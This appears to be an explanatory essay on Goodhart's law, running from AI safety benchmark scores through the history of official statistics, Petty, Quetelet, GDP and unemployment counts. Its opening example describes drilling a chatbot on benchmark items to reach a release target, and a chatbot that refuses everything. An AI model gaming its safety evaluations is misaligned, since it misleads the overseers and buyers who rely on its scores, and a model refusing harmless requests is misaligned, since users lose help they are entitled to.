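# Aggregate Safety Metrics for AI: How Statistics Came to Govern and How Targets Distort What They Measure

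## What an aggregate safety score is, and what Goodhart's law says

An aggregate safety score is one number or grade that combines the results of many tests of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves. Developers publish such scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and a company or public authority can require a minimum score for release or purchase. Official statistics, the figures a state collects and publishes about its population, economy and institutions, came to be used in a similar way. States first counted people and goods to learn what resources they had. Over three centuries, they came to govern with these figures, and officials began to reward and penalise people by them. Critics noticed that a figure often became a worse guide once rewards depended on it. This complaint is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles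 Goodhart: a statistical regularity or measure tends to become less reliable once someone uses it for control.

### A safety score in miniature

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot is safe. Safety here covers everything the chatbot might do when millions of people use it. Nobody can observe all of that, so the tester writes 200 requests. Half are harmful, such as asking how to poison a neighbour's dog. The other half are harmless, though some sound similar, such as asking how to keep a dog away from rat poison. The chatbot passes if it declines a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. A grader marks each answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the score is the average of the 200 marks.

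A metric is any rule that turns observations into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An average of benchmark results is an aggregate score because it combines many results into one number. It is also a proxy, a metric that stands in for something the tester cannot measure directly.

The table uses three invented chatbots to show what information the average keeps and loses. The refusal rate is the share of all test requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones.

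| Chatbot | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests answered | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| B | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| C (declines everything) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A and B have the same score, but B helps with three times as many harmful requests. C is useless, but it scores badly only because the tester included harmless requests, and it would get a perfect score on the harmful half alone.

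Suppose the developer's management rules that no chatbot scoring below 85% may go on sale. That 85% is a target, meaning a value of a metric that someone is rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing. When the developer approves a chatbot for release because it has reached 85%, that approval is a certification, a decision that a system meets a stated standard, on which permission, purchase or trust depends. A regulator's legal approval and an auditing firm's private certificate are also certifications, with different consequences for a developer that fails. Chatbot A needs ten more passes to reach the target. Its engineers can make it better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones, or they can drill it on the 200 items. Drilling would be gaming, which means raising a metric in ways that do not serve its purpose.

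### Goodhart's remark and British money

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to hold down inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy. They could not control inflation directly, but past data seemed to show a stable relationship between the amount of money people held and the nation's income in current prices. If that relationship continued, a bank could influence income, and through it prices, by controlling the quantity of money.

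At the Bank of England, where Goodhart was an adviser, economists estimated the relationship with equations of roughly this form:

ln M(t) = b₀ + b₁ ln Y(t) + b₂ ln P(t) + b₃ ln(1 + r(t)) + γ ln M(t−1)

M is the stock of money in quarter t, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on assets people could hold instead of money. The last term allows for delay, since each quarter people close only a fraction, 1 − γ, of the gap between the money they hold and the money they want to hold. Goodhart and Crockett published estimates of this kind in *The importance of money* in 1970. Two years later a colleague, Lionel Price, judged such equations accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy.

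Between those two papers, the Bank changed the system that had produced the data. For years it had capped bank lending, while the large clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed deposit rates. The 1971 reform, which Goodhart (2014) recounts in *Competition and Credit Control*, abolished both the caps and the cartel.

*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank paper by Hacche, then tested the equations by fitting them to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and comparing their forecasts with the next ten quarters. If the relationships had held, about one forecast in twenty should have missed by more than two standard errors. For M3, a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing deposits, eight of the ten forecasts missed by that much, all of them too low. For M1, a narrow measure that excluded those deposits, only two missed by that much. Over the period, M1 grew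 by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

Hacche traced most of the failure to the reform. Once the banks were free to compete, they bid for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit, which companies could hold and trade. M3 grew because deposits now earned more interest, not because their holders planned to spend more. At times the deposit rate rose above the rate at which the best corporate customers could borrow, so companies took out loans just to redeposit the money. These loans increased M3 but financed no spending. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation for M3, the fit improved, but this did not explain all of the error.

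One part of Goodhart's account comes especially close to the law named after him. To restrain lending, the Bank could call for "special deposits", funds that commercial banks had to place with it. The calls were meant to leave the banks with less money, but they pushed the banks to bid harder for deposits. This narrowed the margin between borrowing and deposit rates, which made it more profitable to borrow money and redeposit it. The calls therefore increased the quantity they were meant to control and also made it less informative.

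Goodhart drew the lesson in a paper given at a conference in Sydney in 1975 and reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The paper called the experience of the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy", and remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart's later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on the limited observation that by 1975 such regularities had broken down in many countries, and that in most of them the breakdown was worst for the aggregate the authorities had chosen as their target.

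That pattern is suggestive, but luck may also help explain it. Each country had picked the aggregate with the most stable record, and the best of several records is usually partly due to luck. The chosen aggregate would probably have become somewhat less stable even if nobody had acted on it.

The British episode also differs from the cases for which people now cite the law. Companies that borrowed in order to redeposit wanted the interest and gained nothing from their effect on M3, which at that stage was an indicator that the Bank watched. M3 remained a good count of deposits, but the inference from that count to spending failed because it had depended on banking rules that the authorities themselves had removed. This is close to the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy alters people's behaviour and with it the relationships that economists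 estimated under the old policy. *Goodhart's law* acknowledges the similarity but adds that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and may overlook manipulation in order to claim success.

### Campbell's law and Strathern's sentence

The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with people who have a stake in the number. Writing in the mid-1970s about the evaluation of social programmes, he proposed that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator itself will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more likely it will be to distort the social process it is supposed to monitor.

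Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, illustrate both. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise theirs. Officers could leave complaints unrecorded if they did not expect to solve them, which made the statistic unreliable. The pressure also affected the courts, changing who was punished and for how long. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that, according to the research Campbell relied on, the burglar had probably not committed.

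Campbell claimed that the more an indicator is used, the more pressure it comes under and the more likely distortion becomes. He made this claim for "at least" the United States, admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and thought that some indicators, including the census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively free of these problems.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence most people know as Goodhart's law. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge applied mathematician, credited Strathern with restating the law "more succinctly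 and more generally", but that generality is a problem. Her sentence leaves out money, governments and statistical relationships, as well as the word "tend". Taken literally, it means that every measure made into a target stops being a good one, however weak the incentive and however closely the measure matches the goal.

Strathern is more careful in her next sentence, where she says, in substance, that the more people come to expect good examination results, the worse examinations become at telling candidates apart. This can happen without cheating. If every candidate studies hard and scores 95%, the examination has encouraged them to study but no longer ranks them. Whether it has "ceased to be a good measure" depends on what the examiner wanted it for.

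An objection by the economist Noah Smith, quoted in the blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, shows why the law's wording matters. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease. Governments acted on that regularity by requiring food workers to wash their hands and by teaching the habit in schools, and the correlation is still there. Smith takes this as proof that Goodhart's original wording is false, but that wording describes a tendency, which can survive an exception. The example does refute any version without that qualifier, including one from Goodhart's book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, quoted in the profile *Charles Goodhart*, in which a regularity that a government relies on for control "will collapse". The example also suggests when targets are safe. Washing hands prevents disease, so people who respond to the pressure by actually washing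 them bring about the result the government wants. A target for *reported* hand-washing might work less well, because people could meet it without washing their hands.

The most quotable version of the law has the least support. Goodhart's evidence concerns a relationship between two economic quantities after a change of regime, and Campbell's concerns indicators whose subjects stand to gain or lose by the results. Neither shows that every target ruins its measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that wider use may have made the term ambiguous, and divide the failures it covers into kinds, each with its own mechanism.

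It is also disputed who stated the idea first. Jeffrey Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell did, in versions dating back to 1969. A talk Campbell gave in 1971 circulated widely for two decades before a journal printed it as *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991). Jerome Ravetz's 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* also discussed how people game tasks with subtle goals, but did not state a law. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) treats Campbell and Goodhart as having noticed the problem independently, with Campbell first.

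### Accuracy and meaning

People cite these statements in support of two different complaints, and the evidence for one does little for the other.

The complaint about accuracy is that turning a measure into a target makes it a worse guide to the thing measured. Suppose chatbot A scored 80% before anyone trained it for the score, and its engineers then train it until it scores 95%. A tester can write new requests of the same kinds and compare the results to see whether the new score predicts how the chatbot will treat requests outside the test as well as the old one did. It may well do so if the training taught the chatbot to recognise danger, or it may do so only partly if the chatbot improved by less than the score suggests.

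The complaint about meaning is that people who work to a number come to understand the goal as whatever the number records, which some scholars call a constitutive effect. Campbell described a case that shows how this differs from the other complaint. Around 1970, private contractors in an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, gave extra teaching to pupils who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had delivered them. A new test could have shown how little the scores reflected the pupils' general learning, but it could not have answered the contractors, who denied that they had agreed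 to produce general learning.

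## From political arithmetic to the national statistical office

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote about states that routinely collected figures. Few if any European governments did so in 1660. Officials kept many registers, such as tax rolls, customs lists and conscription records, but used them one entry at a time. *Statistics and Politics in the 18th Century* (Behrisch 2016) describes this as reading along the rows without adding up the columns. A tax collector checked how much land a peasant held and how much he owed, but hardly anyone totalled the land farmed in the whole district. Italian city states had occasionally counted their inhabitants since the fourteenth century, but such a count usually produced one figure for one purpose, and nobody compared it with other figures.

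### Graunt and the London bills

John Graunt, a London merchant, added up the columns in the bills of mortality, weekly lists of burials and christenings that the city's parish clerks compiled. Graunt believed that the bills began because of plague, since the earliest he knew of dated from the epidemic of 1592 and the continuous series began with the epidemic of 1603. *The London Bills of Mortality* describes an older printed bill, from a plague year about thirty years before 1592.

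Graunt published his *Natural and Political Observations* in 1662. It is included in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty, vol. 2*, because some readers have thought that Petty wrote it, though the editor considers Graunt the more likely author. The book describes how parish clerks got their figures from "searchers", elderly women under oath who viewed each body, asked about the illness and reported a cause of death. The clerks sent in their totals on Tuesday, and by Thursday households that paid four shillings a year had the printed bill. Most subscribers only checked whether burials were rising. In plague years the rich used the bills to decide whether to leave town, and tradesmen to guess how much business to expect.

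Graunt put the same lists to new uses and questioned their accuracy. He compared plague deaths with deaths from other causes and concluded that in plague years about a quarter more people died of plague than the searchers reported.

His best-known calculation concerned the population of London. Experienced men told him that millions of people lived there, and one claimed that the city had gained two million between 1625 and 1661. Graunt had been afraid to attempt a count because of the biblical story of King David, whom God punished for numbering his people, but this claim provoked him into it. He saw at once that if London had six million inhabitants and buried 15,000 a year, only one person in 400 was dying annually, which was far too few. He then made his own estimate in four steps:

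1. Londoners christened about 12,000 children a year.
2. A woman of childbearing age had about one child every two years, so there were 24,000 such women.
3. There were about twice as many women aged 16 to 76 as women aged 16 to 40, so he supposed twice as many families as childbearing women, or 48,000.
4. A family had eight members on average (a couple, three children and three servants or lodgers), which made 384,000 people.

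In effect, he multiplied births by 2 × 2 × 8, or 32.

Graunt checked the result in two other ways. In some parishes he found three deaths a year for every eleven families, so 13,000 deaths implied about 48,000 families. He also took a street map, guessed that 54 families lived in each square of 100 yards by 100, and counted 220 squares inside the city walls, which gave 11,880 families. About a quarter of all burials took place inside the walls, so the whole city had about 47,520 families. The two estimates agree closely, but they cover only the number of families and don't test his assumption that a family had eight members. If the average was six, London had about 288,000 people. Even so, no plausible family size would put the population in the millions.

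The method was less accurate outside London. For a Hampshire parish with 58 burials a year, Graunt's multipliers gave a population of 1,856, but the number of people who took communion there suggested 2,700 or 2,800. Graunt realised that he had applied London's death rate to a healthier place, where about one person in 50 died each year, compared with one in 32 in London. He found the error only because he had a second source to check his estimate against.

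Graunt also estimated how many of every 100 children conceived would still be alive at later ages. The bills listed causes of death, not ages, so he guessed from the childhood diseases that 36 died before the age of six. He supposed one lived to 76, and filled the gap with numbers that fell by a roughly constant proportion: 64 alive at six, 40 at sixteen, 25 at twenty-six, and so on down to six at fifty-six. To work out how many men London could arm, he subtracted six from 40 and took 34% of the city's 199,112 males to be between 16 and 56, or nearly 70,000 fighting men. This was a mistake, because 34 is the number out of every 100 who die between those ages. In a population of constant size with Graunt's death rates, about 40% of the people alive would be in that age range.

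Graunt thought that knowing the number, ages and trades of the people was necessary for "good, certain, and easie Government". A ruler with this knowledge could predict what people would consume and where commerce might succeed. But Graunt was unsure whether anyone except the sovereign and his chief ministers ought to have the figures.

### Petty puts a value on the people

After the English army put down the Irish rebellion that began in 1641, the authorities planned to pay the soldiers with land taken from the rebels. William Petty, the army's physician, offered in 1654 to survey the land, and by March 1656 he had mapped nearly all of the soldiers' share. Donnelly, in *From Political Arithmetic to Social Statistics*, calls the survey "an inventory of spoils for the victors". Petty then did most of the work of dividing the land among the soldiers.

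Petty later coined the term "political arithmetic" for reasoning about affairs of state in "Number, Weight, or Measure". An example is *Verbum Sapienti*, a short tract on taxes he wrote around 1665, when England was at war with the Dutch and plague had struck London. In the tract, which appears in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty, vol. 1*, he calculated what the English people were worth.

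| Quantity | Petty's figure |
|---|---|
| Population of England and Wales | 6 million |
| Yearly spending per person | £6 13s. 4d. |
| Total yearly spending | £40 million |
| Value of all land, buildings, livestock, goods and money | £250 million |
| Yearly income from that property | £15 million |
| Yearly income that labour must supply | £25 million |
| Value of the people | £417 million |
| Value per person | £69 |

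Petty calculated the labour figure by subtracting property income from total spending. He valued the nation's property at 16⅔ times the yearly income it produced (250 ÷ 15), and applied the same multiple to labour to get its capital value. He reasoned that a population, unlike an individual, lasts as long as land does.

He concluded that taxes should fall on property and labour in the proportion of three to five, since property brought in £15 million and labour £25 million. Under the existing system, he said, some people paid four times what they should. He also argued that if plague killed 100,000 people, the kingdom lost nearly £7 million, so spending £70,000 to prevent it would have saved a hundred times its cost.

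Petty's inputs were weak. No census supported his population figure of six million, and the official count of plague deaths for 1665 was 68,596. More seriously, he counted what people earned without deducting what they consumed. By his own figures, the average person's labour brought in £4 3s. 4d. a year, well below the £6 13s. 4d. that person spent. If he had deducted living costs, the plague would have appeared as a gain to the survivors. Whether it appeared as a loss or a gain therefore depended on a choice about what to count, which could not be settled by arithmetic.

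Petty was fairly open about the quality of his data. In the preface to *Political Arithmetick*, published in 1690 after his death, he wrote that any false figures were "not so false as to destroy the Argument", and that the government had the power to establish the true ones.

Charles II recommended Graunt to the Royal Society, but Behrisch points out that neither the king nor his successors showed interest in using political arithmetic to govern. For about a century it remained the work of scholars and private individuals, who developed its analysis of births and deaths for purposes such as insurance. In 1753 the House of Lords rejected a bill for a British census.

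### *Statistik* and the harvest tables

The word "statistics" comes from a different tradition. Barber (2024), in *Reckoning the Nation*, notes that most histories trace it to *Statistik*, a term in a 1749 book by the German scholar Gottfried Achenwall. Achenwall's science described everything notable about a state, including its land, people, climate, government, agriculture, trade and culture. It did so mostly in words and needed little calculation, whereas political arithmetic used a few numbers to try to calculate what a state could do.

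Governments began to count on a larger scale in the 1760s. The Seven Years War of 1756 to 1763 had wrecked public finances in France and the German states, and rulers wanted their economies to grow. Many German principalities took censuses that sorted people by age, sex and occupation and covered farming and trade. The cameralists, German writers on state administration, urged officials to collect such detail so that they could intervene in local problems. Governments combined the censuses with older tax rolls and parish registers and used the totals for planning.

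In France the main subject was grain. Since the 1720s officials had drawn up harvest reports to foresee local shortages in time to move grain or restrict trade. From the late 1750s the government sent out printed tables with twelve columns and told the intendants, the royal governors of the provinces, to add up the entries. Most replies expressed the harvest as a fraction of a "normal year", and ministers noticed that hardly any harvest reached normal. Behrisch traces this to taxation. The Crown had long granted tax reductions when crops fell short of normal, so by the time anyone in Paris tried to use the measure for economic analysis, peasants and local administrators had come to call a harvest normal only if conditions had been ideal.

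By then ministers wanted the reports for a different decision, whether to free the grain trade. The physiocrats, French economists who saw agriculture as the basis of all prosperity, argued that France grew more grain than it consumed and should let merchants trade it freely. The government began to free the trade in 1763, but reversed course in 1770 after shortages, price rises and popular resistance. Joseph Marie Terray, who became finance minister that year, opposed the physiocrats and hoped to use national totals to disprove the surplus they claimed. In 1773 he told the intendants to stop sending fractions and report the number of bushels of each grain.

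Nobody knew how much land France had under crops, so the intendants could not simply multiply area by yield. Terray suggested starting from the number of ploughs in each village:

harvest = ploughs × seed sown per plough × grain harvested per unit of seed

Some administrators objected that the use of ploughs varied from place to place and that a field might grow different crops from year to year. Terray then asked for the amount of seed sown in every village, by crop and soil. Peasants knew much of this, but the state had too few local staff to collect it, and many villagers and tax officials did not want to disclose it. Officials could easily obtain crude, unreliable indicators but seldom better ones.

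The results were uneven. The eastern province of Franche-Comté supplied quantities by the early 1770s, while poorer provinces such as the Limousin sent none, so officials in Paris could not compute a total for the kingdom. One official in Amiens reported a harvest six times as large as the usual estimate for all of France because he had overestimated the area of his district. Terray had more success with population. A survey of births in selected parishes contradicted the popular belief that France was losing people, which Rousseau and others had presented as proof of the monarchy's decay.

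### Bureaus, censuses and the average man

In the nineteenth century this work passed to permanent offices. The United States had held its first national census in 1790, to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and repeated it every ten years. Britain took its first census in 1801, and Prussia opened a statistical bureau in 1805. Belgium set up a central statistical commission in 1841 under the astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, and other European countries copied the model. National statistics also became a mark of a proper nation. In *L'ère du chiffre*, Beaud and Prévost (2000) recount how the reformer Joseph-Charles Taché complained in 1865 that Canada had the worst statistics in the world.

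The bureaus counted every year and printed what they found. Donnelly cites an estimate by the philosopher Ian Hacking that the volume of printed numbers grew some 300,000-fold over the century. Long annual series let readers notice regularities that occasional counts could not have revealed. The number of undeliverable letters at the Paris post office hardly changed from year to year, and the same was true of the number of suicides in each district of the city and the proportions of suicides by drowning and by poison. The proportions of murders committed with each type of weapon also seemed nearly constant.

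Eighteenth-century writers had known of a few such regularities, above all the slight excess of boys among newborns, which some took as evidence of God's design. The regularity of crime and suicide was more surprising because these acts seemed to depend on individual will. Many statisticians concluded that constant causes must be at work in society and began to speak of social laws. The German statistician Adolph Wagner imagined a despot who decreed each January how many people would marry, kill themselves or commit crimes that year. Wagner observed that no ruler could enforce such an order, yet society produced the same result without one.

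Some of this steadiness is arithmetic. Suppose that each of a million people independently has a one in 5,000 chance of suicide in a given year. The expected number is 200, and the standard deviation is about 14, the square root of 200. In roughly two years out of three the count will fall between 186 and 214, although nobody can say who will die. Differences between individuals cancel out in a large population, but its size does not keep the underlying chance at one in 5,000 from one year to the next. The real discovery in the annual tables was therefore that such chances often changed slowly. The tables did not show what determined those chances, or that they would stay the same if conditions changed.

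Quetelet gave this way of thinking its most famous concept, the average man. He analyzed the chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers and found that they followed the bell-shaped curve now called the normal distribution, which astronomers used to describe errors in repeated measurements of a single object. Quetelet interpreted the soldiers' measurements similarly, as if there were one ideal size and accidents in each man's life had caused him to deviate from it. He admitted that the average man was a fiction, but treated him as the true type of the group.

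The curve describes how the measurements spread around their mean. It would look the same if nature had no aim, so it does not support that reading. The idea still had a lasting effect. Statisticians could now describe a whole population by its averages and rates, and compare it with another without knowing much about the people in either. Donnelly considers this the main break with political arithmetic. Petty had counted the king's subjects as part of the king's resources, whereas Quetelet's contemporaries studied a society that had its own rates regardless of who ruled it. Governments could then try to change those rates, and some scholars consider the statistics themselves an instrument of power.

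Comparing countries required common categories. The International Institute of Statistics, which began publishing its *Bulletin* in 1886, spent years on this problem. Barber documents its members' debates over how to define employers, employees and family members and how a census should treat domestic work. In 1898 they adopted a standard list of occupations for worldwide use. By 1900 statisticians were trying to settle such questions between countries, though Terray had been unable to settle them between French provinces.

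### When did official statistics begin?

Historians of statistics have usually dated official statistics to the bureaus that opened after 1800, and treated earlier work as a preliminary stage at best. They have relied mainly on printed sources, such as the bureaus' own publications, the journals of statistical societies and the books of men like Quetelet. Behrisch argues that this account leaves out several decades in which governments were already using statistics. Before 1800 officials mostly wrote their tables by hand, and the tables stayed in the archives. A 1771 table from Lons-le-Saunier in Franche-Comté has 34 columns and more than 50 rows, and covers the inhabitants, land and produce of each parish. The word "statistics" has also misled people, because for most of the eighteenth century it meant verbal descriptions like Achenwall's.

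The archives show that the bureaus inherited a good deal. Local officials had spent thirty years learning to fill in uniform tables, and some served in the new administrative bodies after the Revolution of 1789. Peasant communities now cooperated and sent in fuller harvest figures than before. Those in the Auvergne sent more than the government had asked for.

The evidence that numbers guided decisions is weaker for France. The government ended free trade in grain in 1770 because of shortages and unrest, three years before Terray demanded harvest figures in bushels, and it never obtained the national total he wanted. Ministers did believe that figures ought to decide such questions, whereas Graunt and Petty had met with indifference. The German principalities are a better example of statistics in use because they based their planning on actual censuses.

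Part of the dispute depends on what counts as statistics. Behrisch counts figures as statistics only if officials added them up, related them to one another and drew general conclusions, which excludes ordinary tax lists but includes the harvest tables. Donnelly, who dates the change to about 1820 to 1850, is looking for the idea that a population has stable rates of its own, which did depend on the long printed series. Behrisch's archives do not show that this idea existed in the 1770s, because Terray's officials were still trying to find out how much grain there was.

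## How statistics became an instrument of governing

Nineteenth-century statistical bureaus mostly described how a society had changed. In the twentieth century, governments began to commission figures to decide what interest rate to set, how much to spend or which school to inspect. For these decisions, they needed numbers that arrived quickly, covered the whole country and meant the same thing everywhere.

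### From describing to steering

Speed came from sampling. Most nineteenth-century statisticians tried to count everyone, and some thought samples too speculative, as the American historian Porter (2015) recounts in *Quantification in the History of the Social Sciences*. Practical needs helped to change their minds. Officials in late imperial Russia, for example, took up sampling while managing budgets for communities of recently freed serfs. The statisticians Arthur Bowley and Jerzy Neyman later used probability theory to work out how far a sample was likely to mislead. If a share p of all workers is unemployed and statisticians pick n workers at random, the standard error of their estimate is

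√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 5% unemployment and a sample of 60,000 workers, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points, so about 19 estimates in 20 would fall within 0.2 points of the truth. The formula does not include the size of the population, so a large country needs hardly more interviews than a small one. A government can have a national figure every month for a small fraction of the cost of a census.

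National accounts gave governments a picture of the whole economy. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets presented the US Senate with estimates showing that national income had fallen by about half since 1929. The British economist John Maynard Keynes used similar estimates in 1940 to ask how much the government could spend on the war before demand outran production, and James Meade and Richard Stone compiled official British accounts for this purpose in 1941. The best-known total in such accounts is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year for final use:

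GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Because the two sides must balance, officials can work out what else must change when one item grows. Suppose an economy can produce at most 100 and the government raises its purchases from 20 to 50. The other items must then shrink from a total of 80 to 50, and the government can choose whether to do this through taxes, rationing or inflation.

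National income totals depend on choices about what to include, as Petty's valuation of the people did. Statisticians leave out unpaid housework, so GDP falls when a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her for the same work. Kuznets wanted to exclude spending on arms because he thought it added nothing to welfare. Wartime governments included it because they wanted to know what their economies could produce. After the war, French planners used national accounts to forecast output and negotiate investment with industry, while Soviet planners set output targets that factories had to meet.

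From the 1980s, governments increasingly used numbers to manage their own services. *Governing by Numbers* (Miller, 2001) describes an earlier version of this in business. In the early twentieth century, accountants began to calculate in advance what each factory operation ought to cost, and then compared each worker's results with that standard. Firms later extended the idea to managers. Head office could now specify the percentage return it expected and let the manager choose the investments. Miller points out that a doctor, a schoolteacher or a social worker can be managed in the same way. Ministries adopted performance indicators, such as waiting times and examination results, and sometimes ranked institutions by them in league tables. England began publishing examination results for every secondary school in 1992. Schools and hospitals responded partly by improving and partly by gaming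 the figures.

### Unemployment, from definition to interest rate

During the Depression of the 1930s the United States had no regular count of people out of work, and rival estimates differed by millions. A federal agency began a monthly sample survey in 1940. Its successor covers roughly 60,000 households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the results. Interviewers do not ask people whether they are unemployed. They ask what each person did in a particular week, and the bureau applies a definition to the answers. Anyone who did even an hour of paid work counts as employed. A person counts as unemployed if he or she had no work, was available for it and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff do not have to have looked. Everyone else is outside the labour force. The rate is then

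unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

If 93 people have jobs and 7 are looking, the unemployment rate is 7%. If one of the seven gives up looking, the rate falls to 6 ÷ 99, or 6.1%, although nobody has found work.

In 1982 the British government changed its unemployment count from people registered as looking for work to people claiming unemployment benefit. After that, ministers who tightened the benefit rules also lowered the official count, and critics accused Margaret Thatcher's government of fudging it. Porter makes the general point that a tighter definition both saves the state money and reduces reported unemployment. A household survey avoids this weakness because its definition does not depend on who qualifies for benefit.

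The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses the unemployment rate when it sets interest rates. In December 2012, with unemployment just under 8%, it announced that it would keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and forecast inflation stayed at or below 2.5%. Unemployment fell faster than the bank had expected, partly because people left the labour force. By early 2014 it was 6.7%, and in March the bank withdrew the threshold and said it would look at a wide range of information instead. The figure was still a sound count of people who met the definition of unemployed, and nobody had manipulated it, but it had become a less informative guide to how many more people the economy could employ, which was what the bank wanted to know.

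### How a figure lets a distant office act

Alain Desrosières, a leading historian of statistics who worked at the French national statistical office, treats statistics as both a tool of government and a tool of proof in *La statistique, outil de gouvernement et outil de preuve* (2008). In his account, governing with statistics requires people to quantify things, which they do by first agreeing on a convention and then measuring. The convention makes unlike cases equivalent. A laid-off welder and a graduate looking for a first job have little in common, but each adds one to the number of unemployed.

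Desrosières had helped to write such a convention. From 1978 to 1981 he and his colleague Laurent Thévenot revised the list of occupational groups that French statisticians used to describe society. The old list put artists, clergy and teachers under "others". They moved these occupations into the same broad group as managers because their members were highly educated, though their incomes were modest. *Alain Desrosières and the Parisian Flock* (Didier, 2016) reports that they also traced the list's division between employers and employees to the nineteenth century, and its ranking of jobs by level of qualification to the 1930s. They concluded that official categories record the outcome of past social conflicts. The American sociologists Aaron Cicourel and John Kitsuse held instead that officials impose their own categories on the people they count. The history of the French list supports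 Desrosières, though officials elsewhere have had more freedom to set categories, as the British change of 1982 suggests.

Clerks, interviewers or coders then apply the convention. In the foreword to Mennicken and Salais's *The New Politics of Numbers*, the sociologist Wendy Espeland notes that coding often takes hundreds of decisions about whether a case belongs in a category, and that coders must learn written rules to make those decisions consistently. The results can then be used far from where they were collected. Rose's *Governing by Numbers* (1991) borrows Bruno Latour's term "centre of calculation" for the office where standard records arrive from far away and officials add and compare them. An official there can see that one region has twice the unemployment of another, and send it more money, without having visited either. Terray never obtained harvest figures that allowed such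 a comparison across France.

The people being counted then react, which changes what the next count finds. To claim unemployment benefit, people have to enrol and usually have to show that they are looking for work, which is part of the definition of unemployment. Porter is careful to say that government offices do not put people out of work by counting them, but they do encourage people without work to fit the category, which makes it sharper and easier to count. Desrosières (2012), in *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?*, argues that for this reason no one can isolate a moment of measurement that is independent of how the figure is used. Statisticians who see their job as reflecting reality without bias tend to regard such feedback as a nuisance, but Desrosières thought they should study it. His case histories show that this feedback occurs but not how large it is, and for many statistics it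 may be slight.

### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argues that officials adopted numbers for political reasons, rather than because numbers had worked in physics. Officials replace judgement with quantitative rules when other people have stopped trusting their judgement. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and harbours. In the 1930s, as federal spending on water projects grew, Congress required the engineers to show that the benefits of a project exceeded its costs. Opponents challenged their figures, and the engineers responded with stricter and more uniform methods. These methods had to survive legal and administrative challenge, so the engineers put prices on recreation, scenery and human lives, despite doubts about whether this made sense. Whatever they did not quantify tended to be left out of the decision. Porter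 contrasts them with French state engineers, whose secure position let them use similar calculations with more discretion.

The comparison gives evidence for the argument, because both groups had the mathematics but only the one under attack bound itself to rules. The argument explains why officials adopt such rules, not whether the rules lead to better decisions. Porter himself describes the change as a sacrifice of meaning for objectivity, by which he means freedom from personal bias.

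Pricing a view and a life in dollars is an example of commensuration, which Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define in their influential article *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) as comparing different things according to a common metric. It turns differences in kind into differences in amount. This makes decisions easier, and Porter adds that it helps non-specialists choose between complicated options. Espeland and Stevens also treat it as a form of power, because whoever sets the common scale decides which differences will count. Some people refuse the comparison. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes how the Yavapai of Arizona opposed a federal dam that would have flooded most of their reservation. Planners could put a value on the land, but the Yavapai held that it was part of who they were and that no sum of money could compare. The government eventually chose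 a plan without the dam.

Rose argues more broadly that numbers help make democratic government possible. Votes decide who holds power, and census counts decide how many seats each district gets. Officials need figures to run programmes, and citizens need to be at ease with figures to judge the results. In Rose's words, democratic power is "calculated" and "calculating" and "requires citizens who calculate". He also thinks that numbers help to create the things they describe. People can argue about "the economy" or "the crime rate" as a single thing that rises and falls because someone has added up the cases. When a formula distributes money between local authorities, a political choice can look like a technical one.

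Rose offers this as a hypothesis, and parts of it would be hard to test. The claim about elections is plainly true. The claim that numbers constitute the economy is easy to overstate, since people lost their jobs in the 1930s whether or not anyone counted them. The later figures let the government treat those losses as one national problem and tell whether it was getting better.

### The same figures in citizens' hands

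People without power also use numbers against those who have it. *The politics of calculation* (Demortain, 2019) points to a second body of research that documents this. Residents near toxic waste sites have collected their own data on disease, and campaigners have devised indicators of gender equality and quality of life to draw attention to neglected problems. The idea is old. Magna Carta demanded one measure of wine, ale and corn for the whole kingdom, which, as Espeland notes, protected common people from cheating. Porter gives the example of Karl Marx, who took much of the evidence for *Capital* from official British inquiries, which he praised as honest.

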